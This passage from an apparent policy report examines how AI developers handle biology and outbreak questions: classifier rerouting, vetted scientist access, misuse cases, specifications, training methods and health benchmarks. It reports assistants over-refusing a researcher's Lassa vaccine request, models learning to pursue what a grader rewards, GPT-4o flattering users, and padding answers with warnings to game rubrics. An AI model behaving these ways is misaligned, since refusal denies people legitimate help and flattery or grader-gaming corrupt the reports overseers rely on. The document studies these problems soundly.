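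When a classifier flags a biology question to Fable 5, Anthropic's system usually sends it to a weaker model instead of refusing it. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, and by August it was Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and the weaker model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. This gives malicious users less capable help while still answering people with harmless questions. But the weaker model also improves with each generation, so this limits the danger only if Anthropic keeps checking what that model can do.

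Software built on Fable 5 through Anthropic's developer channel does not automatically reroute flagged questions. If a hospital built an outbreak assistant this way without setting up a substitute model, a flagged question would go unanswered.

Account review can catch things that a classifier misses, because investigators can look at many conversations together. For Fable 5 and the other models in its class, Anthropic introduced a rule that it would keep all traffic for 30 days, log any human access to it and use it only for safety. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but that total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how often people seek help with dangerous biology.

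### Access for vetted scientists

Both companies let some scientists use models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, in April 2026 for selected business customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI would reserve it for organisations that do legitimate research, focus on human health and have strong security.

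OpenAI has a separate scheme for its main models, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. An organisation must prove its identity and show that the research fits its mission, and the applicant must prove that they work there and have authority to apply. The terms allow vaccine and diagnostic development, public health work and several other uses. The organisation must have controls against misuse by its own staff, name someone to oversee access, and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

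Anthropic's most capable biology model is Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards for vetted users. Life scientists apply for access through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

| Scheme | Who can apply | What they get | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations doing legitimate biology research | OpenAI's main models for approved biology work | Proof of identity and affiliation, internal controls, 24-hour reporting |
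| OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense Program | Qualified teams in any country working on defences | Free use of GPT-Rosalind through the developer channel | A detailed proposal, and a plan to share the results |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards | Vetting, and 30 days' data retention by default for Mythos |

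The biodefence scheme seems the best fit for outbreak work, since it covers disease modelling, surveillance and treatments. But its application form is like one for a research grant. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, applicants must describe the project, the budget and how they will share their results. OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive and gives no deadline for a decision. This may suit a university planning a year's work, but not a laboratory that already has unexplained samples.

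### Evidence of misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases of scientists using Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Three involved research on viruses, and two involved toxins that might also lead to medicines. The scientists had got round Anthropic's ban on use in certain countries, and the company closed the accounts it found. It withheld the names of people, institutions and countries, and wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that uncertainty about the scientists' aims was one reason for withholding the names.

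These cases show that scientists doing risky work want to use leading models, but not that anyone has built a weapon with Claude's help. In one case, Anthropic judged that the help had been mostly clerical. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's interpretation because the company left out the details they would need. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considered adversarial, most of the about 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

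Anthropic favours combining classifiers for the most dangerous subjects with verified access for legitimate scientists. It concluded that classifiers alone would not be enough. They cannot reliably detect why an expert wants an answer, so any setting will block some useful work or let through some dangerous work.

The cases also show the limits of verification. The people involved were working scientists, some with state support, and at least one worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context. Confirming someone's employer would stop an impostor, but not a government laboratory with a hidden purpose. The laboratory's own scientists may not know that purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

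### Evidence of over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a dangerous one. A Nigerian researcher described an apparent example. After Nigeria's government asked scientists to develop vaccines against Lassa fever, a viral disease that people in West Africa usually catch from rodents, the researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek for help with a vaccine design. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their answers. DeepSeek helped much more, and the researcher now has a design to test in the laboratory.

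This is one person's account, and it doesn't include the exact wording of the requests or the model versions. Nobody yet knows whether the vaccine will work. But the researcher reasonably asks what a safeguard achieves if another company's model gives the answer anyway. The blog post *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* makes a similar argument against regulation, saying it would delay access to the most advanced capabilities by less than a year because of Chinese models.

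A delay can still be useful because it gives vaccine makers and security agencies time to prepare for what the next freely available model will be able to do. The argument for restricting a model is strongest when that model can do things other models can't, and weakens as they catch up. It never justified restricting help that a weaker model could give just as well. Even a few months' delay is a burden for the Nigerian researcher, whose country has Lassa fever every year, and most people who write safety rules will not share that burden.

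The launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 brought wider complaints. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Anthropic was sending questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model. Anthropic had expected this, and later wrote that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at first because the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months.

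Anthropic's published figures are limited evidence about over-refusal in biology. At launch, the company reported that its safeguards affected fewer than 5% of all sessions, whatever their subject. If one session in 50 had concerned biology, the classifiers could have diverted all of those sessions without the total reaching 5%.

On 7 August Anthropic announced that a new classifier had reduced biology diversions by about 85% in its own tests. The company had checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. If it caught this research as well as the old one did, most of the requests diverted at launch must have been ones that Anthropic did not want to restrict. The reduction does not show how many of the remaining diversions are mistakes, or how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Virologists would also count the errors differently, since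 Anthropic regards a diverted virology question as a success.

By September, Anthropic had written that biology was among the subjects with its lowest rates of wrongly blocked requests, but it gave no number. To discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, it also charges users for biology requests that its classifiers stop before any answer appears, so a laboratory would pay even when a legitimate request was blocked this way. To measure over-refusal properly, someone would have to give each assistant a representative set of legitimate questions from outbreak laboratories and count how many it refused, rerouted or answered badly.

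### Whether to loosen safeguards in an emergency

Wrongly blocking a question does more harm during an outbreak. A laboratory that waits two weeks for permission may get its answer after the virus has reached another province. But an emergency also gives impostors a believable excuse, and malicious requests are harder to notice when thousands of unfamiliar people suddenly have good reasons to ask about the same virus. A developer who loosens a filter for the outbreak can tighten it again afterward, but can't take back what people have learned.

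The benefit of looser safeguards depends on what is delaying responders. In the Ebola outbreak, the laboratory work took only one of the ten days between the first alert and the identification of Bundibugyo virus. A less restricted assistant could have done little to shorten that step. It might have prompted somebody to suspect Ebola earlier, but a well-tuned filter should already allow clinical questions about which diseases fit a patient's symptoms.

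Developing a vaccine takes months, so AI has more time to make a difference. OpenAI gave the vaccine coalition CEPI access to GPT-Rosalind on 29 May, two weeks after the laboratory result. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned CEPI's work on the current Ebola outbreak but did not say what the coalition would use the model for. A company can quickly vet a large, well-known organisation like CEPI. The people most likely to go without access are staff at small laboratories with an urgent technical question and no existing agreement.

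Changing the filter for everyone is also slow. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting its rules, consulting experts and retraining the classifier before the August update. Giving more people verified access is faster and less risky, because the public filter stays as it is. The company would also know whom to contact if something went wrong.

Someone still has to decide when an emergency justifies giving laboratories access to a restricted model. AI companies now make most of these decisions, though they lack a health ministry's accountability and case reports. They could instead wait for WHO to declare a public health emergency of international concern, which would give everyone the same public signal. But in May 2026 WHO did so only after the laboratory had identified the virus, too late to help with that work. A national ministry could act sooner, but a government might also use this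 power to get a restricted model for laboratories that have nothing to do with the outbreak.

The US government can also affect who gets access. In 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5. When it later announced that export controls on the model had been lifted, it restored access for some American organisations with the government's approval. A foreign laboratory that relied on such a model could lose access during an outbreak because of a decision that neither it nor its government had any part in.

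### Verifying a laboratory quickly

The existing checks suit large institutions. OpenAI's terms mention background checks where appropriate, regular reviews of who has access, and separate duties for staff with special privileges. They also make most customers liable for certain costs if someone misuses the access, and a ministry's lawyers might take weeks to approve that liability. Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists requires a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit research institution, who can then add the rest of the laboratory. A technician in a mobile testing unit in Ituri may have no principal investigator to apply through.

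Organisations that already know the laboratories could vouch for them. The national laboratory in Kinshasa works with mobile units in the affected provinces, and Africa CDC and WHO work with national laboratories across the continent. A developer could vet a few of these organisations before an outbreak and let them approve access for named staff within hours. They would have to revoke access just as quickly and accept some responsibility for mistakes. Access could expire after a month and cover only work on the current outbreak.

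This would not remove every obstacle. Anthropic bars users in some countries, whatever their profession. A laboratory might also be unwilling to send unpublished findings about its patients to an American company that keeps them for 30 days. A body that vouches for its own government's laboratories cannot offer much assurance about that government's intentions. Limiting what each user can ask for would help, since staff who test samples do not need help designing new molecules.

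### Restricting dangerous data

Some researchers want to control AI models' training data as well as their answers. In February 2026, more than 100 researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and elsewhere backed a proposal to restrict a small class of new data about pathogens. They are most concerned about data that links a virus's genes to how it behaves, because a model trained on it might help design a more dangerous virus.

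Iraola Iribarren describes the five proposed levels in *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*. Everyday biology data would stay open to all. Basic data on viruses, such as genetic sequences, would require a login. The third level would cover data on the properties of animal viruses, and the fourth would cover the same data for human viruses. Data on human viruses that scientists had altered to be more dangerous would have the strictest controls. Data providers would verify researchers, log access and mark the files so that they could trace a leak.

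A few developers already leave such data out. The team behind Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. But Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky and have to guess. Excluding the data from one model also achieves little if it stays online, where others can train on it. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Pannu said that "legitimate researchers should have access" but that nobody should post the data where people can download it anonymously.

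Pannu also said that the concern was about specialised biological models, not ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude. That distinction has become less clear. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 four months later, it reported that models of this class had beaten specialised protein models at a prediction task from gene therapy, without any training for that task.

The most obvious objection to restrictions is that they slow down science. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) raises it and quotes Guerra, a RAND researcher who thinks it is good that biology has been open by default. Guerra still supports tiered access to the data most easily misused and large public projects to produce data for curing diseases. The proposal addresses the objection by saying that most data would stay open and governments would review the restrictions regularly.

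Outbreaks are a harder case for the proposal than ordinary research. Scientists in China published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and the first volunteer received an experimental vaccine against it nine weeks later. A login requirement would probably not have delayed that work much, provided anyone could register within minutes. But the second-strictest level covers how a human virus spreads, how ill it makes people and whether it resists vaccines, which are the facts responders most need to share in the first weeks. The published summaries of the proposal do not explain how its rules would apply during an outbreak.

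Restrictions could also make countries less willing to share data. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Congolese scientists might reasonably object if they uploaded data about their own patients and then had to ask an American or European institution for permission to use similar data. A restricted database would need to give quick access to the laboratories that supply it, which would require the same fast verification that AI companies have yet to provide.

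## Writing the behavior down and training it in advance

Safety classifiers affect which questions about a pathogen reach a model, but not how the model answers them. To shape the answers, developers write a behavior specification, which describes how their models should act, and train the models to follow it. They have to do most of this before anyone knows what the next outbreak will be.

### What the published specifications require

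OpenAI has revised its specification, the Model Spec, repeatedly since 2024. The revision of 29 October 2026 is built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes following professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the absolute prohibitions and the order of authority essentially unchanged.

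OpenAI (2025) set out that order in an earlier version. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from companies that build products on the model, then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and the model can drop them when the context suggests it should. Web pages that the model retrieves have no authority to give it orders. If a page tells assistants to recommend ivermectin for hantavirus, the model should treat that as a claim to assess. The same applies to instructions on a health ministry's page, however reliable its facts are.

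Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec consists of defaults that users and companies can change. Truthfulness and objectivity are among these defaults, but only an explicit instruction can override them, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). A student preparing for a debate can ask for the best case for closing borders. But the model should not slant an answer about vaccines because it guesses that the user distrusts them.

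The 2025 version also promised ChatGPT's users "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information", which would clearly include how to avoid catching Ebola. The promise names no trustworthy sources and covers OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI only encourages other companies to do the same. Adapting ChatGPT to a particular country must not override the Spec's stronger rules, except where the law requires it. A government that outlaws "rumours" about an outbreak could therefore affect what ChatGPT tells people in that country, though OpenAI also promised to be open about significant changes of this kind.

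According to OpenAI's announcement, the first Model Spec, from 2024, already listed "Express uncertainty" among its defaults. It ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The ranking is sensible, but it assumes that an answer is either right or wrong. In early June 2026, "18% of confirmed Ebola patients have died" was correct as a count of deaths so far but badly wrong as a forecast of the share of patients who would eventually die.

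Anthropic wrote its constitution, published in January 2026, mainly for its model Claude to read. Under the constitution's honesty standards, Claude should match its confidence to the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. Claude should give balanced information where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should always point them to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if a company has restricted it to another subject.

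Anthropic's usage policy is separate and binds customers. The version that took effect in September 2025 prohibited using Claude to spread false health information. If a business used Claude to give consumers medical advice, it had to have a qualified professional review the output and disclose that AI was involved. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policy has barred tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement, but neither company's rule stops an ordinary user from asking about a fever.

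| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Be truthful about what the model does not know | Express as much confidence as the evidence supports |
| Official sources | ChatGPT should provide trustworthy safety information | Evidence can justify departing from an official position |
| Contested facts | Stay objective unless someone explicitly asks for one side | Be balanced where evidence is ambiguous and plain where it is clear |
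| Health advice | Follow professional norms and support the user's own decision | Give frank, specific information, as a knowledgeable friend would |
| Dangerous information | Never help create biological weapons | Never give serious help with a biological weapons attack |

Google's published guidelines for the Gemini app come closest to mentioning an emergency. They tell Gemini to avoid inaccurate statements that could seriously harm someone's health or safety, such as erroneous disaster alerts and medical information that conflicts with established consensus. The medical example would rule out presenting baking soda as an Ebola cure, but would not help with a question that has no consensus yet, such as how Andes virus spread on the MV Hondius.

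Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for AI models in September 2026. According to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026), the draft is mainly about keeping humans in control of very powerful AI, and Microsoft intends it to guide models from 2027. It therefore came too late to shape how assistants answered questions about this year's outbreaks.

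An assistant has to apply all these provisions in the same way to a question about Bundibugyo virus as to one about back pain, and none of them changes when WHO declares an international emergency.

### Rules or judgment

A developer can give a model firm rules or train it to weigh each case. OpenAI relies more on written rules. It says they let people predict what a model will do and tell whether a surprising answer is a fault or a deliberate choice. It also says rules help because a model has access only to the conversation, which rarely includes the user's full situation. And it thinks people should be able to read and dispute the trade-offs, because intelligence alone can't settle how much risk is worth taking.

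Anthropic prefers judgment to rules in most cases. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, but argues that judgment adapts better to situations nobody foresaw. It also worries about what a model learns from following a rule when the rule doesn't help. In Anthropic's example, a model that always recommends professional help when people discuss emotional subjects might learn that protecting itself matters more than the person's needs. A model that ends every answer about Ebola with "see a doctor", even when the user is a doctor, might learn the same thing.

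The two companies differ less than this suggests. Anthropic says it wants Claude to show "skill, judgment, nuance, and sensitivity", but it keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgment in situations that a model's instructions do not address. Mowshowitz still thinks the contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, widened.

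A rule that contains a factual claim can go out of date when the claim comes into doubt. In 2021, Facebook banned claims that the coronavirus was man-made, then dropped the ban less than four months later. The Model Spec's rules for uncertainty and objectivity have held up better because they describe how to handle evidence without asserting particular facts. Some rules also become unnecessary as models improve. The Spec once included a rule that models should show their work before answering a difficult calculation, but OpenAI reports that its models now learn this without the rule.

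Judgment is harder to check than rule-following. A reviewer can easily see whether an answer mentions emergency services, but has to know what the evidence showed that day to decide whether the answer was suitably confident. Two reviewers may disagree, and a model that has judged familiar cases well may still fail in an unfamiliar one. These problems are serious in an outbreak because most cases are unfamiliar and few people outside the outbreak response know the evidence well enough to review an answer.

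Developers include example answers in their specifications partly to narrow this gap. OpenAI's examples usually pair a good response to a hard request with a bad one. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October revision have obvious answers and so don't show what to do in difficult cases. Outbreak questions are often difficult because two values conflict. A man who wants to fly home to Bunia for his brother's funeral has a right to decide for himself, but funerals are one of the main places where Ebola spreads.

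The October text discusses this kind of conflict in general terms. A model fails people if it follows their instructions only literally in cases they did not anticipate, or if it decides for them what they "really" want. OpenAI says the model should raise overlooked consequences and let the person choose. In the funeral case, it could explain the danger of touching the body and how safe burials work, but the man would still decide whether to go. The text does not settle how hard the model should press when other people could be infected too.

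### From a written rule to a trained model

Publishing a rule does not change a model. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so those models may not yet be trained to follow it. Training can also teach something that contradicts the Spec, fail to cover rare situations, or produce correct answers for reasons that don't hold in other situations. An outbreak combines the last two problems, because it is rare and differs from the cases used in training.

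*SpecEval* (2025) tested how closely 16 models from six developers followed their developers' own specifications. The researchers took more than 100 statements from these documents, wrote requests that tested each one, and had the developers' models judge whether the answers complied. Compliance differed between developers by up to 20%. Because models did the judging, a model and its judge could misinterpret a rule in the same way.

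### Training on example answers

The simplest method is to show a model good answers. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, contractors wrote answers to many of about 13,000 requests, and OpenAI trained the model to reproduce them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each request in another set. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjusted the first model to produce answers that the second scored highly. This last step is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

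Trained with this method, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should use only a supplied text, compared with 41% for the model it was based on. Both models are now very old, but an assistant summarising a WHO report faces a similar task.

But the same kind of training can damage calibration. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 before this training to 0.074 after it. This may be partly because people tend to prefer answers that sound sure.

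### Training a model to reason from a written text

Anthropic's original method, Constitutional AI, trains a model using written principles. In the first stage, the model criticises and revises its own responses (Fortune, 2026). It answers a request, reads a principle, finds where its answer falls short and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replace some of the human rankings that training would otherwise use.

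OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. Guan and colleagues described it in December 2024, and it works in four steps:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant part of the specification, and reasons about how the rules apply before it answers.
2. A second model grades these attempts against the specification, and the researchers keep the good ones.
3. They remove the specification from the examples and train the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided.
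4. Reinforcement learning then rewards further answers that a grader, which can see the rules, judges to comply with them.

In OpenAI's tests, the trained models were harder to trick into harmful answers than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. The second result is encouraging for nurses and laboratory staff whose questions resemble dangerous ones. But the tests did not involve an outbreak, and OpenAI describes the method as "not a complete solution". Because the model has memorised the rules, a developer that rewrites one must retrain the model or put the new text into its instructions.

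### Reinforcement learning against clinicians' rubrics

OpenAI worked with 262 doctors to write the rubrics, or lists of grading criteria, for its HealthBench conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the most points it could have earned.

Suppose a doctor gives an answer 10 points for sending someone with chest pain to emergency care, 5 for asking when the pain began, and −8 for presenting a guess as a diagnosis. An answer that sends the person to hospital but tells them they are having a heart attack, without asking when the pain began, earns 10 − 8 = 2 points out of 15, or 13%. An answer that sends them to hospital, asks when the pain began, and doesn't present a guess as a diagnosis scores 100%.

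To train with rubrics, researchers have a model write several answers to the same question. A second model scores each answer against the criteria, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The doctors write the criteria once, and the grading model can apply them thousands of times.

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). They trained a small open model on medical questions, grading its answers either with rubrics or with a single overall mark. Rubrics raised the model's score on 1,000 HealthBench conversations by up to 28% relative to the single mark. Language models wrote the training rubrics with the help of reference answers, so the experiment supports detailed criteria in general but doesn't show what clinicians add.

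OpenAI announced in January 2026 that more than 260 doctors had given feedback over 600,000 times on its models' health answers. Its GPT-5 model had scored 46% on the hardest HealthBench questions in August 2025, compared with 32% for the earlier o3. OpenAI changed many things between those models, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the doctors' feedback.

Rubrics can also go out of date. If a criterion from June 2026 gave points for saying that no vaccine designed for Bundibugyo virus had entered an efficacy trial, it would have penalised the correct answer after 30 November. Criteria about asking where a user has been or giving warning signs would still have been valid.

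### Training models to admit ignorance

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses can therefore only gain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that this teaches models to bluff, and suggest penalising wrong answers instead. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, the penalty is

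penalty for a wrong answer = t ÷ (1 − t)

With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it does better on average by saying that it doesn't know. Without the penalty, its expected score would be 0.8 points, so it should guess.

OpenAI illustrated the problem by comparing two of its models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model would rank higher on accuracy alone, although it made almost three times as many errors.

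Wei and colleagues tested a training method based on the same idea in *TruthRL* (2025). They gave a model one point for a correct answer, none for declining and minus one for a false answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% for answering. This reduced false answers by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

These results concern questions with known answers. The model learns to recognise what it doesn't know, but in an outbreak it also has to recognise what nobody knows. Before the laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, a model would have had to search to learn that nobody knew what had caused the deaths in Mongbwalu.

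### Learning to please the grader

Any training method that scores answers can teach a model to pursue the score. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded.

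Something similar reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. *SpecEval* cites this as a breach of the company's own specification. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. A model trained this way might tell someone frightened after contact with an Ebola patient that they are probably fine, because people like to hear that.

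A rubric written by doctors is a better target than users' approval, but if it gives points for each warning and doesn't penalize length, a model can raise its score by adding warnings. A sick person may then have to read fifteen warnings to find the one that matters.

### Which parts can change after an outbreak starts

Developers have to choose where to make a correction, and the quickest corrections are usually the most superficial. The cases below come from ordinary faults, routine updates and elections.

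| Part of the system | Documented change | Time it took |
|---|---|---|
| Interface notice | X made Grok show a link to Vote.gov before answers about the 2024 US election | About three weeks after state officials complained |
| Instructions | OpenAI told GPT-4o to flatter users less | Two days after it released the faulty update |
| Retrieved sources | Some chatbots used Full Fact's corrections after publication | Days, without any change to the model |
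| Safety classifier | Anthropic narrowed its filter on biology questions in August 2026 | Several weeks |
| Model weights | OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o | About a day, because that version already existed |

The first and last rows show that the speed of a change depends only partly on its type. Adding a notice is technically trivial, but someone has to decide to do it. A company can quickly replace a model's weights with an older version, but no older version includes information about a new outbreak. Training a model on new facts and testing the result takes much longer.

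Instructions can also supply facts that are missing from the training data. After the 2024 US presidential election, Anthropic added a short note naming the winner to Claude's published instructions, because Claude's knowledge of the result was unreliable. The company could have added a note about Ebola in Ituri just as easily. But a note doesn't cover anything that happens after its last edit, so a case count in it would have been wrong by the next day.

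Changing an assistant's instructions quickly has risks too. In May 2025 someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing the instructions and adding checks on who could alter them. During an outbreak, such checks would delay a necessary correction by a few hours but make it harder for one employee to change what millions of people hear about a vaccine.

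OpenAI commits to never using its own instructions in products such as ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, but this commitment would not prevent an honest mistake in a hurried update.

### What developers did about elections

Elections are the best-documented case of developers sending users to official sources. As in an outbreak, the facts vary by place, official answers exist, and a wrong answer can do harm that a later correction can't undo.

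Before the 2024 US election, ChatGPT sent people who asked how to vote to CanIVote.org, a website run by the association of state election officials. OpenAI reported about one million such responses in the month before the vote. On election day and the day after, about two million responses to questions about results told people to check news organisations such as the Associated Press and Reuters. These counts of responses don't measure how many people visited the sites, or whether the referrals helped anyone meet a deadline they would otherwise have missed.

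Anthropic showed American users a pop-up linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting service, explaining that it did not train its model often enough to provide current information about particular elections. It also published tests of two other changes, using questions about the 2024 European Parliament elections. Adding the model's training cutoff to its instructions improved how often answers mentioned the cutoff by 47.2%. Further training to recommend authoritative sources improved that behavior by 10.4%. These figures measure different behaviors, so they don't show that instructions work better than training, but changing the instructions took far less work.

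Google took a stricter approach and stopped Gemini from answering many questions about elections, referring people to Google Search instead. This prevented errors but also withheld correct answers to easy questions. In March 2025, long after the vote, TechCrunch found that Gemini sometimes still would not name the sitting US president. A similar block on questions about Ebola would have stopped an assistant from telling someone in Bunia not to touch a dead relative's body.

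Grok had no such measure when Joe Biden left the presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, it falsely told users that the deadline for changing the ballot had passed in nine states, and the claim reached millions of people. The top election officials of five states complained that X had left the claim uncorrected for ten days, and X then added the Vote.gov notice.

Facebook's notices during COVID-19 give some idea of how many people follow a link. By mid-April 2020, the company had directed more than two billion people to information from WHO and other health authorities, and more than 350 million of them, about one in six, had clicked. Facebook did not report whether the people who clicked learned anything or behaved differently.

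Developers also had advantages with elections that they would lack in an outbreak. They knew the date years ahead, and official pages about registration and polling places existed before anyone asked. In early May 2026, a notice for people in Mongbwalu could have linked to general advice about avoiding infection, but not to a page that named the disease.

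## Testing the behavior before and during an outbreak

Most tests of whether training has worked need right answers to grade the assistant against. In a new outbreak, testers have to write those answers before anyone knows them, and the right answers then change. A tester who wrote a question in early June 2026 about the share of confirmed Ebola patients who had died would have recorded 18% as the right answer. By late August the right answer was 48%, and the test would have marked it wrong.

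PubHealthBench, a test from the UK Health Security Agency, has this weakness. In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) describe making 8,090 multiple-choice questions from 687 government guidance documents. They copied the guidance from the government's website on 8 January 2025, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks. A model that answers from newer guidance can lose marks. Harris and colleagues automated the question writing partly so that they could update the test, but they can update it only after an agency publishes new guidance.

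Testers can avoid the problem by grading behavior that is right whatever the facts turn out to be, such as asking a user with a fever where they have been.

### HealthBench and its successors

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests much of this behavior. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation, and GPT-4.1 checks that reply against criteria written by doctors. The conversations are grouped by themes that include emergency referrals, seeking missing context and responding under uncertainty, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025).

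HealthBench's emergency theme has 482 conversations. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports that in 453 of them, one verdict had the most support among the doctors. The doctors judged 139 to be emergencies and 134 not to be, and said the other 180 depended on facts the user had not given. A fever after a trip to Uganda is the same kind of case as those 180. For such cases, HealthBench accepts a reply that either asks for the missing facts or explains what to do under each possibility.

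Models are still relatively weak at asking users for information. *InclusionMed* (Nie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sorted the criteria of HealthBench Professional, a newer version of HealthBench, into eight categories and compared ten leading models. Gathering and clarifying information had the lowest median pass rate, at 66.1%, and was the worst category for seven of the ten models. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate in this category, at 74.2%.

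HealthBench's uncertainty theme covers ambiguous symptoms and weak medical evidence. *ClinAlign* (2026), a project that trains models on clinicians' preferences, distinguishes uncertainty the user can resolve by giving more details from uncertainty that requires an examination or a test. Neither category fits Mongbwalu in early May 2026, where the cause would have remained unknown even if a user had described every symptom and seen a doctor. HealthBench predates both outbreaks of 2026, so it can't show whether a model recognises that nobody has an answer yet.

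Hedging is also hard to grade. *JADE* (2026) tried another automatic grading method on HealthBench conversations and had mixed results on uncertainty and missing context. The paper explains that graders must judge subjectively when a model should ask a question or express doubt.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives recent scores, out of 100, for four versions of the test:

| Version | What it contains | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
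|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | All 5,000 conversations | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 1,000 difficult conversations | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | Criteria that several doctors agreed on | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 525 conversations with clinicians | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On the main test, a model loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and shorter answers gain points. The adjustment reduces the benefit of adding many warnings, but it could also penalise a long answer that a frightened user needs.

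HealthBench, the main test, no longer separates good models well. OpenAI believes the test is approaching a "noise ceiling" for leading models, beyond which differences in score are a poor measure of quality. *InclusionMed* ran HealthBench on eight models of very different strength and dropped it from its rankings because the scores were too close together, with a standard deviation of no more than four points.

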